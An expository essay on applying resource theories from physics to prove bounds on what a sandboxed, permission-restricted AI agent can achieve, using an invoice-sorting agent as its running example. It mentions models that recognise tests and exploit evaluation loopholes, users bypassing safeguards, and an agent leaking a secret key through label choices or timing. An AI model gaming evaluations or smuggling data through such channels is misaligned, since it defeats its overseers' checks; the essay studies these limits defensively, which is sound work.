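# Resource theories as a way to prove limits on what a permission-restricted AI agent can achieve

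## The question and a running example

A resource theory is a mathematical framework for working out what an agent can achieve when it may use only certain operations. It defines a set of objects and the operations the agent may use on them, called free operations. We can then study which objects the free operations can turn into which others. The results are often limits. For example, if the free operations never increase some quantity, an agent that starts with little of it ends with little of it. Physicists use resource theories to study heat, quantum entanglement and other scarce resources.

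AI agents raise a similar question. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as an AI system that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes agents that operate a user's browser or whole computer, often with broad access to private files or email, and that fraudsters can hijack. One response is to restrict the agent, for example by giving it access to only one folder or capping the payments it can make. Resource theory might make it possible to prove that an agent under such restrictions cannot bring about certain outcomes.

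### The form of the theorem

The goal is to prove that no policy, however intelligent, can bring about X with these permissions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the odds of each action, based on everything it has observed so far. The proof has to cover every policy because an agent follows no fixed script. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal and revises its course within limits of information, resources, authority and time.

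Write F for the set of permitted operations, s for the situation at the start, and X(π, s) for the most of the unwanted outcome that can follow when the agent acts on policy π. The theorem then has the form

for every policy π that uses only operations in F: X(π, s) ≤ b,

where b is a number that depends on F and s alone. With b = 0 the outcome never happens. With a larger b it can happen, but only up to that amount. Intelligence has no place in the formula. A cleverer agent finds a better π, and the bound already covers the best π there is.

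No one can list every policy, so a proof usually reasons about individual operations instead. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a very simple case. Suppose an agent starts with a budget μ, every step that changes anything uses at least c, and nothing refills the budget. After N such steps at most μ − Nc remains, and the budget cannot fall below zero, so N ≤ μ/c. An agent that starts with 100 units and uses at least 5 per step can take at most 20 such steps, whether it plans them carefully or picks them at random. The proof relies only on a limit on each step, so it holds for any order of steps. The bound fails if any useful operation uses none of the budget or if any operation refills it. The remaining budget is what resource theorists call a monotone, a quantity that no free operation can increase.

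*The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* (2016) writes α ▷ A to mean that an agent with resource α can use it to bring about A. We want to prove that this formula is false for every resource α the agent holds.

### Testing and alignment

A test shows what an agent did on the inputs someone tried. If an agent sorts 3,000 sample invoices without an error, a standard calculation puts its error rate below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that future invoices will resemble the sample and that the agent will treat them the same way. Either assumption can fail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT was evaluated for several months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often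 distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. After a joint exercise that tested agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged that traditional evaluation methods give too little reliable insight into how autonomous agents behave.

How far a test can mislead depends a good deal on whether the programs it checks were designed to defeat it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A check that ran each program for 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Seven of the checkers were quicker than running the program for the full time allowed, and each failed against the adversary written for it, at every time limit tried. An intelligent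 agent with a motive to pass looks more like these adversaries than like the random programs.

Alignment, in a common definition given by Singapore AISI, is the work of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its makers or operators intended. Researchers know little about what goals today's systems have, if any, so most of the work in practice targets behaviour. An aligned agent may be able to drain an account but choose not to. The theorem sought here would have to hold even for an agent that tried to take the money.

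*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for guarantees of this strength because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". The paper is the closest precedent for the form of the theorem, but it obtains its guarantees differently. Its main proposal is hardware that runs only code carrying a proof that it meets a specification, and it concedes that the inner workings of language models appear far too messy to verify easily. A limit based on permissions requires no proof about the agent's own code.

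### A limit that cleverness does not remove

The second law of thermodynamics is the best-known limit of this form. It implies that an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat into work (1 − 300/600). This limit depends only on the two temperatures, so no engine design can exceed it. If an engine seems to, its inventor has overlooked a source of energy or a colder place to dump the heat.

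*Resource theories of knowledge* (del Rio, Krämer and Renner, 2015) opens with a famous apparent exception. A wall with a small door divides a box of gas. An observer who knows only the gas's volume, temperature and pressure can do nothing useful with the door. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who knows the position and velocity of every molecule, lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One side heats up, and the demon extracts work. The observer and the demon can perform the same operations and differ only in what they know.

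The demon seems to break the second law only if we ignore what it knows. It has to store what it learns about the molecules, and clearing that memory takes at least as much work as the sorting yields, an argument that goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer. Similarly, the description of s should include everything an AI agent knows at the start, or the bound may be wrong. For example, a model could use a password it picked up in training to open an account that nobody thought to put on its list of permissions.

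*A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gives an example from outside physics. It treats compass-and-straightedge constructions as a resource theory in which drawing lines and circles is free. No one can construct a circle and a square of equal area from a blank sheet. If the sheet already contains such a pair, many other figures become possible. The limit therefore depends on both the tools and what is already on the sheet.

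The analogy is weakest at enforcement, because no one has to enforce the second law, whereas a sandbox is usually software, and software has faults. A theorem about permitted operations applies to a real system only to the extent that the system allows those operations and no others. Dalrymple and colleagues place the same condition on their guarantees, which hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings.

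### The invoice agent

In the running example, a company uses an AI agent to sort invoices. The agent reads 20 invoices a day and can also read a folder that holds a 128-bit key, a secret string of 128 zeros and ones. It can act only by sending a clerk exactly one of four labels for each invoice: approve, hold, reject or query. The clerk pays the approved invoices, up to €1,000 each, into accounts in a supplier register that the agent cannot edit.

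| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that observes, chooses actions and pursues outcomes | The AI model with its tools for reading and labelling |
| Policy | A rule that gives the agent's next action, or the odds of each action, from everything it has observed | "Approve whatever matches an order", or "spell out the key in labels" |
| Sandbox | An environment that limits which operations an agent can perform and what it can reach | The program that shows the agent its files and passes on one label per invoice |
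| Permission | An operation that the rules let the agent perform directly | Sending the label "approve" |
| Authority | Every effect the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs and people | A payment, which the clerk makes because of the label |
| Protected outcome | The event or change that the restrictions should prevent | Someone who sees the labels learns the key, or money goes out against a false invoice |

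Permission and authority differ even in this small example, because the agent can cause a payment although it has no permission to pay anyone.

Counting gives two raw figures. A choice among four labels carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 20 labels carry at most 40 bits a day. Twenty approvals at €1,000 pay out at most €20,000 a day. Every policy produces one of the 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences of labels for a day, and none of these sequences pays out more than €20,000.

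These ceilings depend on details of the set-up, such as the requirement that the agent give each invoice exactly one label. If it could also stay silent about an invoice, it would have five options each time and could send about 46 bits a day. If it could choose when each label arrives, it could send more through the timing. A ceiling of 40 bits a day prevents the agent from sending a whole 128-bit key in one day, but not over a week. The bound on money allows €20,000 of bad payments every day, though the register ensures that none of it goes to an unlisted account.

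Neither figure depends on anyone judging an invoice correctly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar example, an assistant that sends email and makes transfers through a gate that checks each action before it takes effect. (Ray calls the security rules that the gate enforces "policies", which are different from an agent's policy.) The gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient exactly, because it only has to keep a running total. To enforce a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes about what counts as personal data. The invoice bounds use only facts that a gate can check exactly: the number of labels, the size of a payment, and which accounts are in the register. They don't cover whether an invoice is genuine, which is a matter of judgement.

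Computer scientists sometimes object that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and Pérez-Acle proves a strong version of this. The result applies to a gatekeeper who enforces a ban such as "never perform the forbidden operation" and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check. Watching programs run will catch every violation, but no set of rules can clear all the safe programs without also clearing some unsafe ones. The invoice bounds avoid this problem because they hold for whatever program sits behind the four labels, so no one has to sort programs. Pérez-Acle accepts that restriction can deliver guarantees where classification cannot, and lists mechanisms already in use, including the Ethereum blockchain's limit on computation per transaction.

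### Where the idea stands

Resource theorists have described their subject in terms that seem to fit permission-restricted agents. Del Rio and colleagues describe it as the study of what agents can do under constraints, which may be laws of physics, technical limitations or the rules of a game. In *Currencies in resource theories*, Krämer and del Rio (2016) call resource theories the foundation of "every impossibility statement", which is surely an overstatement but shows how broad they intend the subject to be. More recently, *A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (2025) applies the approach to computing, describing a computer through two linked resource theories, one for its physical transformations and one for its computations.

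People have mostly only suggested applying resource theories to AI safety. One commenter in an online discussion proposed in passing to borrow the resource theories of quantum thermodynamics, with corrigibility (an AI's readiness to accept correction) and interpretability replacing entanglement and purity. *AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It uses linear logic, in which premises are used up, to argue that an agent's finite resources limit the harm it can do. However, it does not use free operations and monotones, and LessWrong displays it under a notice against machine-written work.

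Category theory, the branch of mathematics in which Coecke and colleagues wrote their general definition, has a larger presence in the field. In a chat thread started by a user called Moby-Dick (2026), the mathematician John Baez wrote that most people working on both category theory and AI safety are involved in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British project. He described the project as telling an AI exactly what to do and checking that it does so.

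Work on budgets for agents comes closer in substance. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from a case in which two agents were stuck in a loop of clarifying questions for eleven days, unnoticed, at a cost of $47,000. Their contracts fix in advance how much text, how many calls and how much money an agent may use, and the budgets it gives its helpers must fit within its own. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that acquire accounts, credentials or further agents during a task, and proves under explicit assumptions that such acquisitions do not amplify authority. Both rules stop a quantity from growing, which is what makes a monotone useful. But no one appears to have published a resource theory of a sandboxed AI that specifies its free operations and derives its monotones.

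Any such theory would have to compare well with three established bodies of work. Capability-based security studies how authority spreads among programs that can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references to objects. Information-flow control limits what an observer can learn about a secret from a program's outputs. Formal definitions of power measure how much an agent in a given situation could achieve across many possible goals.

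## Free operations, conversions and monotones

A fixed budget limits how many steps an agent can take. Resource theories extend this kind of argument to resources that are harder to measure than money. Physicists developed most of the mathematics, but its core does not depend on physics.

### Free operations

A resource theory consists of things, which Coecke and colleagues call resources, and processes that turn one thing into another. In chemistry the things are collections of molecules and the processes are reactions. Even mathematics qualifies, with propositions as the things and proofs as the processes. The definition asks for little beyond common sense:

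- Processes combine in sequence. If one process turns a into b and another turns b into c, running both turns a into c.
- Things and processes combine in parallel. An agent can hold a and b together, written a + b, and work on both at once.
- Doing nothing is a process, and there is an empty thing, written 0, that makes no difference when added to another.

Most resource theories start from a large collection of processes and mark some of them as free, meaning the agent can run them as often as it likes. Doing nothing must be free, and so must any combination of free processes, in sequence or in parallel. In practice, a theorist lists a few basic operations and adds everything that can be built from them. Anything the agent can make from nothing using free processes is also free, and everything else is a resource.

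Resource theories are modelled on the theory of quantum entanglement, which took this form in the mid-1990s. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, can each perform any quantum operation in their own laboratory and can talk by telephone, but they cannot send each other quantum systems. Physicists call these free operations LOCC (local operations and classical communication) and define an entangled state as one that LOCC cannot create. If a third party gives Alice and Bob a maximally entangled pair of particles, they can consume it to transfer one quantum bit between their laboratories, which they could not do with LOCC alone.

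Most of the assumptions are in the choice of free operations. *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules* (Gonda, 2021) illustrates this with the same two laboratories. If we remove the telephone and let Alice and Bob share only random numbers drawn in advance, they can still create the same states from nothing, but the ranking of entangled states changes. Allowing the telephone makes sense for a future quantum internet, since the ordinary internet will exist alongside it, but not for a Bell test, an experiment whose two parties must not communicate.

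If the free set is slightly too generous, the theory can collapse, meaning that everything converts to everything else and no limits remain to prove. Coecke and colleagues give an example in which an agent can perform every reversible quantum operation and discard whatever it does not want. Adding an unlimited supply of completely random states is safe, but an unlimited supply of any other state would let the agent carry out every process as accurately as it liked. Similarly, the outcome of a slightly biased coin is a little predictable, unlike that of a fair coin, and an agent with enough biased coins can concentrate that predictability into a few coins whose outcomes are almost certain.

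A resource can also be a process, such as a single use of a communication line. The agent converts it by running free processes before, after and alongside it. Information-flow control compares channels in a similar way. If the agent holds two single-use processes, the theorist has to decide whether it may feed the output of one into the other. Coecke and colleagues define both versions. Only the version that allows one output to feed into the other process is realistic for an agent that reads one result before deciding on its next move.

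### Conversions and monotones

To prove a limit, we only need to know whether a conversion exists, not how it works. Write s → t if some free process turns s into t. Doing nothing is free, so s → s. A sequence of free processes is also free, so if s → t and t → u, then s → u. These two properties make → a preorder. A preorder can leave s and t incomparable, meaning that neither s → t nor t → s holds.

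Coecke and colleagues illustrate this with a theory of food in which the things are collections of apples and bananas and the only free operation is eating. Two apples and three bananas convert to one apple, but two apples do not convert to three bananas, nor three bananas to two apples.

A monotone is a function M that assigns a number to each thing so that

M(s) ≥ M(t) whenever s → t.

So if M(s) is smaller than M(t), no free process turns s into t. The number of pieces of fruit is a monotone, so two apples cannot become three bananas. If M(s) is at least as large as M(t), the conversion may or may not be possible. For example, three bananas are more pieces of fruit than two apples but still cannot become two apples.

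To show that M is a monotone, we usually check only the basic operations. Suppose that none of them increases M, even when it acts on only part of what the agent holds. Every free process is a finite chain of such steps, so M at the end is at most M at the start. The argument still works if the agent chooses each step based on what it has just observed, provided that M does not rise no matter what the agent observes. This is a stronger condition than M not rising on average.

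### A worked example

Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups and the agent knows only the probability for each cup. The agent can rearrange the cups without looking under them, either in a way it chooses or at random with any odds, and it keeps no record of its random picks. These rearrangements are the free operations. They can spread the probability more evenly but cannot concentrate it, so concentrated probability is the resource. *The resource theory of informational nonequilibrium in thermodynamics* (Gour, Müller and colleagues, 2013) studies a fuller version in which the agent can also add completely random systems and discard systems it holds.

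Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is the standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for p = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and about 1.25 bits for q = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Reshuffling never lowers entropy, so it cannot turn q into p. It cannot turn p into q either, but entropy alone does not rule this out, because going from p to q would raise the entropy.

It is also impossible, as a simple game shows. The agent lifts k cups and wins if it finds the ball, so its best chance of winning is the sum of the k largest probabilities.

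| | p = (1/2, 1/2, 0) | q = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance with one cup | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best chance with two cups | 1 | 5/6 |
| Best chance with three cups | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | about 1.25 bits |

The best chance with k cups is a monotone for every k, because random reshuffling cannot increase it. After a reshuffle, the chance that the ball is under a given set of k cups is a weighted average of the earlier chances for various sets of k cups, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. p and q are incomparable because p has a lower best chance than q with one cup, so p cannot become q, and a higher one with two cups, so q cannot become p.

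These sums also determine when a conversion is possible. A list of probabilities majorizes another list of the same length if its best chance is at least as high for every k. According to *Axiomatic relation between thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropies* (2015), the operations that Gour and colleagues allow can convert one list into another exactly when the first majorizes the second. For example, q majorizes (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), whose sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 1. The agent can make this conversion by swapping the first two cups with probability 1/3. The first cup then has probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and the second has 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3. In general, any possible conversion for n cups needs at most n − 1 random swaps of this kind.

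Nielsen proves in *Conditions for a class of entanglement transformations* that the same mathematics governs entanglement. Each pure entangled state (one about which nothing remains to be known) has a list of probabilities. Alice and Bob can convert one such state into another by LOCC exactly when the target's list majorizes the original's. This reverses the direction for cups, because an even list now means strong entanglement. Nielsen gives an incomparable pair with the lists (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and concludes that there are essentially different types of entanglement. Nielsen also conjectures that almost all pairs are incomparable in large systems, arguing informally that the difference between the two running sums behaves roughly like a random walk as k grows, and so will probably cross zero at some point.

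### Complete sets of monotones

Showing that s and t are incomparable takes at least two monotones, because a single monotone M would need M(s) to be both smaller and larger than M(t). A set of monotones is complete if s → t holds exactly when every monotone in the set is at least as large for s as for t. In the theory of food, the number of apples and the number of bananas form a complete set. For three cups, the best chances with one cup and with two form a complete set. For n cups we need at most n − 1 such numbers, since the chance with all n is always 1. For two cups one number is enough, and entropy will do.

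Gour and colleagues show that the usual second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy does not fall, is inadequate for deciding which conversions are possible. *A Compendious Review of Majorization-Based Resource Theories* (2023) notes that majorization replaces this single inequality with several, whose number depends on the size of the system. Gonda and Spekkens write in *Monotones in General Resource Theories* that researchers used to look for the one correct measure of a resource, mistakenly believing that there was one. They treat the order of resources by convertibility as fundamental and any single measure as an incomplete description of it.

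Coecke and colleagues prove that every resource theory has a complete set of monotones. For each thing i, let Mᵢ(s) be 1 if s can become i and 0 otherwise. If s can become t and t can become i, then s can become i, so Mᵢ(s) ≥ Mᵢ(t). If s cannot become t, then Mₜ(s) = 0 and Mₜ(t) = 1, so Mₜ rules out the conversion.

This set is useless in practice because it contains one monotone for every object in the theory, and to calculate any of them we must already know which conversions are possible. We want to know whether a small complete set of easily calculated monotones exists. A safety limit requires less, because we can rule out a protected outcome with a single monotone whose value is lower for the agent's starting state than for that outcome.

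### Yield and cost

Gonda and Spekkens describe two general ways to construct monotones. Both start from a score f, which can be any function that assigns numbers to things, even one that is not a monotone.

- The yield of s is the highest score among all the things that s can become.
- The cost of s is the lowest score among all the things that can become s.

(If no highest or lowest score exists, the definitions use the number that the scores approach.)

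Suppose that s → t. Then s can become anything t can become, by way of t, so the yield of s cannot be lower than the yield of t. Similarly, anything that can become s can also become t, so the possible sources of t include all those of s, and the cost of t cannot be higher than the cost of s. Yield and cost are both monotones. If f was already a monotone defined on everything, both equal f.

The score can also be defined on only a few standard resources. Krämer and del Rio call a set of standard resources a currency if it meets two conditions. The set must be totally ordered, so that any item in it converts to any other item of equal or lower value. It must also be universal, so that the agent can convert some item into each resource of interest and convert that resource into some item, possibly a worthless one. The cost of a resource is then the value of the least valuable item that converts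 into it, and its yield is the value of the most valuable item it converts into.

Gour and colleagues measure concentrated probability using sharp states. A sharp state is spread evenly over k of d possibilities and has a value of log₂(d/k) bits. The list p = (1/2, 1/2, 0) is a sharp state with k = 2 and d = 3, so its value is log₂(3/2), or about 0.585 bits. This is both the amount needed to make p and the amount that can be obtained from it.

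The list q = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) has a yield of zero. Every outcome has a nonzero probability, and rearranging, adding random systems or discarding systems cannot change that. The only sharp states with no impossible outcomes are the completely even ones, which are worth log₂ 1 = 0.

Making q takes at least 1 bit. To show that 1 bit is enough, we start with a bit whose value is known, (1, 0), and add a completely random system with three possibilities. This gives six joint possibilities, three with probability 1/3 and three with probability 0. We group them into the pairs 1/3 with 1/3, 1/3 with 0, and 0 with 0, then discard the information about which member of a pair is the true one. This leaves (2/3, 1/3, 0). Swapping the last two outcomes with probability 1/2 gives q.

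A sharp state must have a value of at least 1 to be converted into q. The proof uses L = log₂(d × largest probability), which no free operation can increase. Rearranging possibilities does not change L. Adding a random system with m possibilities does not change it either, because d is multiplied by m and the largest probability is divided by m. Discarding such a system divides d by m and raises the largest probability at most m-fold, so L cannot increase. L is therefore a monotone. For a sharp state, L equals the state's value, and for q it is log₂(3 × 2/3) = 1.

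Cost and yield again show that neither p nor q can be converted into the other. Since p costs less than q (0.585 against 1), p cannot become q. Since q yields less than p (0 against 0.585), q cannot become p. Krämer and del Rio also give a condition that guarantees a conversion. If the yield of s exceeds the cost of t, the agent can exchange s for currency and use the currency to obtain t. Their conditions often leave some conversions neither forbidden nor guaranteed. They decide every conversion between resources if each resource has equal cost and yield and can be exchanged in both directions for a coin of exactly that value. Most quantum resource theories have no known currency that achieves this for every resource.

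When an agent holds currency alongside other resources, Krämer and del Rio require that spending the currency does not disturb those resources. They call a currency fair if the amount needed for a conversion does not depend on how much the agent holds. Without fairness, an agent with more currency might need to spend less of it on the same conversion, so the amount calculated for an agent with little currency would not be a safe limit.

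If f(t) is the amount of the unwanted outcome in situation t, the yield of the starting situation is the smallest bound b that holds for every policy. For the invoice agent, if f is the money paid out that day and all 20 invoices are for the full €1,000, the yield is €20,000.

However, calculating a yield means searching through everything the agent could do, which was the original problem. Gonda and Spekkens name this search as the disadvantage of both recipes. The invoice example is easy only because the best strategy, to approve everything, is obvious.

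Often we can avoid the search by finding a simpler monotone M that is never smaller than f. If s → t, then f(t) ≤ M(t) ≤ M(s), so the yield of s is at most M(s). In the budget argument, f is the number of steps taken so far and M is f + b/c, where b is the remaining budget and c is the minimum spent per step. Each step adds 1 to f and subtracts at least 1 from b/c, so M never rises. At the start, M equals the whole budget divided by c, so the agent can take at most that many steps.

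Another method treats the agent as more capable than it is. Researchers often replace an awkward set of free operations with a larger set that contains it and is easier to handle. In entanglement theory, for example, Gonda and Spekkens note that researchers replace LOCC with the broader class of separable operations. Enlarging the set cannot lower the yield, so any upper bound for the larger set also applies to the real agent. The bound may be too loose to be useful, but it will not understate what the agent can achieve.

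### Additive monotones and conversion rates

Some monotones are additive, meaning that the value of two resources held together is the sum of their separate values, M(a + b) = M(a) + M(b). In the theory of food, an additive monotone amounts to a non-negative price per apple and per banana. Knowledge usually isn't additive. Coecke and colleagues describe a theory of proficiency in which a group's skill in arithmetic is that of its best member, so a second equally good mathematician adds nothing. A second copy of a password also adds nothing. The natural monotone in such cases takes the maximum of the two values.

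Fong and Nava-Kopp (2015) show in *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding* that, when the resources are processes, a non-negative measure is an additive monotone exactly when it adds up over processes that run side by side, is zero for doing nothing, and never rises when a free process runs before or after the process being measured. They apply this test to codes, which assign a symbol to each of a finite set of messages, with relabelling as the free operation. For each number i other than 1, the number of symbols that stand for exactly i messages is an additive monotone. These monotones form a complete set, so comparing the counts is enough to decide whether one code converts to another.

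Fong and Nava-Kopp point out that complete sets of additive monotones may not exist, or may be hard to compute. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) shows that, under a technical condition, if every additive monotone is at least as large for s as for t, then s can be converted into t given extra help: many copies converted together, catalysts (things that make a conversion possible and are returned unchanged), and an additional resource that is used up but can be arbitrarily small relative to the number of copies. Additive monotones therefore will not detect that a conversion is impossible if it is impossible only without such help.

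Their main use is to limit conversion rates. The rate from s to t is the largest number of copies of t that the agent can obtain per copy of s, on average, when it converts many at once. If n copies of s become m copies of t, then n × M(s) ≥ m × M(t) for any additive monotone M. So if M(t) is positive,

rate from s to t ≤ M(s) / M(t).

This limit on mass production can be more informative than a limit on a single conversion, because two copies of s can sometimes become two copies of t even when one copy of s cannot become one copy of t. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* also proves that the smallest of these ratios over all additive monotones is the exact rate, once small additional resources are allowed. This result requires the paper's technical condition and applies to things worth at least as much as nothing.

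For the cups, L is additive, with L(p) = 0.585 and L(q) = 1, so the agent can get at most 0.585 copies of q per copy of p. It can reach this rate because many copies of p together form a sharp state, which the agent can use as coins. One hundred copies of p have an L of 58.5 bits, enough to make 58 copies of q. The rate from q to p is zero. No number of copies of q will produce a single p, because every outcome remains possible.

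These figures change substantially if small errors are acceptable. Gour and colleagues derive the rate for conversions whose error shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. This rate depends only on how far each list's entropy falls short of the maximum, which for three possibilities is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The shortfall is 0.585 bits for p and 0.333 bits for q. A large stock of p therefore converts to about 1.75 copies of q per copy of p, three times the exact rate. A large stock of q, which could not produce a single exact p, converts to about 0.57 copies of p per copy of q.

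When many copies are converted together and small errors are allowed, entropy alone determines which conversions are possible, which is why ordinary thermodynamics needs only one inequality. A proof that an exact conversion is impossible can therefore be of very little use, because it may not rule out a near miss. If a near miss would do as much harm as the protected outcome, the definition of that outcome has to include near misses before anyone looks for a monotone.

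## Describing a sandbox as a resource theory

To apply these tools to the invoice agent, we have to decide which of its operations are free, which use something up, and what to include in the description of its situation. We base these choices on the sandbox's permissions, as physicists base theirs on the laws of nature or the equipment in a laboratory.

### From permissions to operations

A permission with no limit on its use becomes a free operation. The invoice agent can read its invoices and the key folder without limit, so reading them is free. Any computation on what it has read is also free. This assumption overstates what any real model can do, but it makes the bound also cover later models that compute faster.

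A permission with a limit becomes a resource. Each morning the agent receives 20 tokens, one for each invoice, and it sends a label through the operation

token + unlabelled invoice → labelled invoice.

The operation is free, but the agent needs a token to run it and cannot make tokens. A cap on messages, spending or calls to an outside service works the same way.

The line between free and limited is partly a matter of judgement. Son (2025), in *Quantum Qomrades*, a thesis on quantum information, points out that resource theories classify every process as either feasible or infeasible, although real difficulty comes in degrees. Son therefore considers the framework more useful for studying idealized cases than as a practical guide. For a safety bound, doubtful cases should count as free. For example, calls to a service that charges a tenth of a cent each count as free if nobody caps the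 bill.

Many sandboxes have several layers, such as one filter for files and another for network traffic. Del Rio and colleagues combine two sets of restrictions by keeping only the transformations that both allow. A conversion is then possible only if it is possible under each set separately. A limit we prove for the network filter alone therefore still holds when the file filter is added.

### What the agent knows

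A description of a situation must cover the outside world, the tokens the agent has left, and what the agent knows. Del Rio and colleagues represent knowledge as the set of situations that an agent considers possible. Before the invoice agent opens the key folder, the set includes one for each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Afterwards, only one key is possible. Learning shrinks the set and forgetting enlarges it. A set V converts to a set W if some permitted transformation takes every situation in V to a situation in W.

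Knowing more therefore never reduces what an agent can achieve, because a plan that works in every situation in V also works in every situation in a subset of V. When it is unclear what an agent knows, it is safer to assume that it knows more, since a limit on a better-informed agent also applies to a worse-informed one.

The same paper defines a restricted agent within a global theory, and the definition suits a sandbox well. The global theory describes everything that matters and every transformation that anyone could perform. The agent has only a subset A of these transformations, which includes doing nothing and any sequence of its own members. It also has a coarser description of the world. Two maps connect this description with the global one. The map e turns the agent's description into the set of all global situations that fit it, and the map h turns a global description into the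 agent's terms. If the agent performs a transformation f from A, what happens from its own point of view is

h ∘ f ∘ e,

which means applying e first, then f, then h.

For the invoice agent, the global theory includes the clerk, the bank account and the supplier register. The agent's description includes the invoices, the folder and the labels it has sent, but not whether the clerk has paid. In that description, "approve" changes one label, but in the global theory the same operation moves up to €1,000. We therefore have to define the protected outcome and check each operation in the global theory, because the agent's interface shows its permissions but not its authority.

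Del Rio and colleagues also call one party's description independent of another party's transformations if the description stays correct whatever the second party does. They note that this matters in cryptography, where the second party may be an unpredictable adversary. The supplier register is independent of the invoice agent in this sense. An accountant who knows the register's contents in the morning still knows them in the evening, whichever labels the agent has sent.

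### Possessing a resource and using it

*The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* provides a notation for the same ideas. The formula α ▷ A means that the agent can use α to bring about A, and two other formulas mean that the agent possesses α and that it is able to bring about A. One axiom is that if an agent possesses α and α ▷ A holds for it, then it is able to bring about A. A sandbox can block this inference either by withholding α, as the company does with the password to its bank account, or by making α useless for A, as the register does by keeping approvals from sending money to unlisted accounts.

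The number of copies of a resource also matters in the logic. α ▷ A and α ▷ B do not together imply that the agent can use α to bring about both A and B, because that could take two copies of α. With one token, the invoice agent can approve or reject a single invoice, but it cannot approve one and reject another. Some resources, such as passwords, are reusable, so a second copy adds nothing.

The paper illustrates this with a crow from a BBC documentary. The crow uses a reusable short stick to fetch two stones, drops the stones into a box to release a long stick, and uses the long stick to reach food. Proving that the crow can reach the food requires adding the axiom that an agent able to get β from α and γ from β can also get γ from α. The basic logic leaves this axiom out because not every agent can put such steps together. Resource theories assume it from the start, which is right for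 a safety bound because the bound has to hold for agents at least as resourceful as the crow.

The logic derives what an agent can do from a list of facts about its resources. If it fails to derive that the agent can cause a breach, the list may be incomplete. To prove that the agent cannot cause a breach, we must also assume that the list is complete, and then give an argument that covers every operation on it.

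### A certificate that covers every policy

A safety bound based on that argument must include the chance that the agent succeeds by luck. In the theory of del Rio and colleagues, "locked" does not convert to "open" for an agent with one guess at a four-digit code, because the agent cannot be sure of opening the lock. But the guess still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

Suppose that in each state the agent chooses a permitted action, and that the state and the action together determine the odds of the next state. (Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.) Let C be the set of states in which the protected outcome has occurred. A certificate is a function g that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

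- g(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- g(s) ≥ 1 for every state s in C.
- From any state s outside C, no permitted action makes the expected value of g at the next state larger than g(s).

The theorem is that, starting from a state s₀,

for every policy π: probability that the outcome ever occurs ≤ g(s₀).

By analogy, if no game in a casino favours the player and nobody can borrow, a gambler who walks in with 2 cents has at most a 2% chance of ever holding a euro, whatever betting system they use.

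We can prove this by stopping the process as soon as the outcome occurs, so that g keeps its value from then on. Let Gₙ be the expected value of g after n steps. The policy may use the whole history and choose at random, but it can only choose permitted actions. No permitted action raises the expected value of g, so no random mixture of them does either. Therefore Gₙ never exceeds g(s₀). Now let pₙ be the probability that the outcome has occurred within n steps. When it has occurred, g is at least 1, and otherwise g is at least 0, so pₙ ≤ Gₙ ≤ g(s₀) for every n. The probability that the outcome ever occurs is the limit of pₙ as n grows, so it is also at most g(s₀).

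A certificate is a monotone on average, so it may rise on some runs if it falls enough on others. The theorem therefore limits the probability of the outcome but does not rule it out.

In principle, this method can always prove the exact limit. Let v(s) be the greatest probability with which any policy can bring about the outcome from s (or the number that these probabilities approach, if no policy attains it). This function is itself a certificate. It is never negative, and it equals 1 on C. It also meets the third condition. If the agent takes some action from s and then plays as well as possible, its chance of success is the expected value of v at the next state. This is one of the policies available from s, so that chance cannot exceed v(s). By the theorem, every certificate is at least as large as v, so v is the smallest one.

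Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues (2018) already proved both results, in *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs*, for programs that mix random steps with free choices. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. They credit control theory, where engineers use very similar functions called probabilistic barrier certificates. The control theorists' systems were purely random, and Takisaka and colleagues add the choices, which the theorem needs to apply to an agent. They also characterise v as the smallest function that equals 1 on C and elsewhere equals the best expected next value over all actions. It has to be the smallest because the function that equals 1 everywhere also meets these conditions but gives no useful limit.

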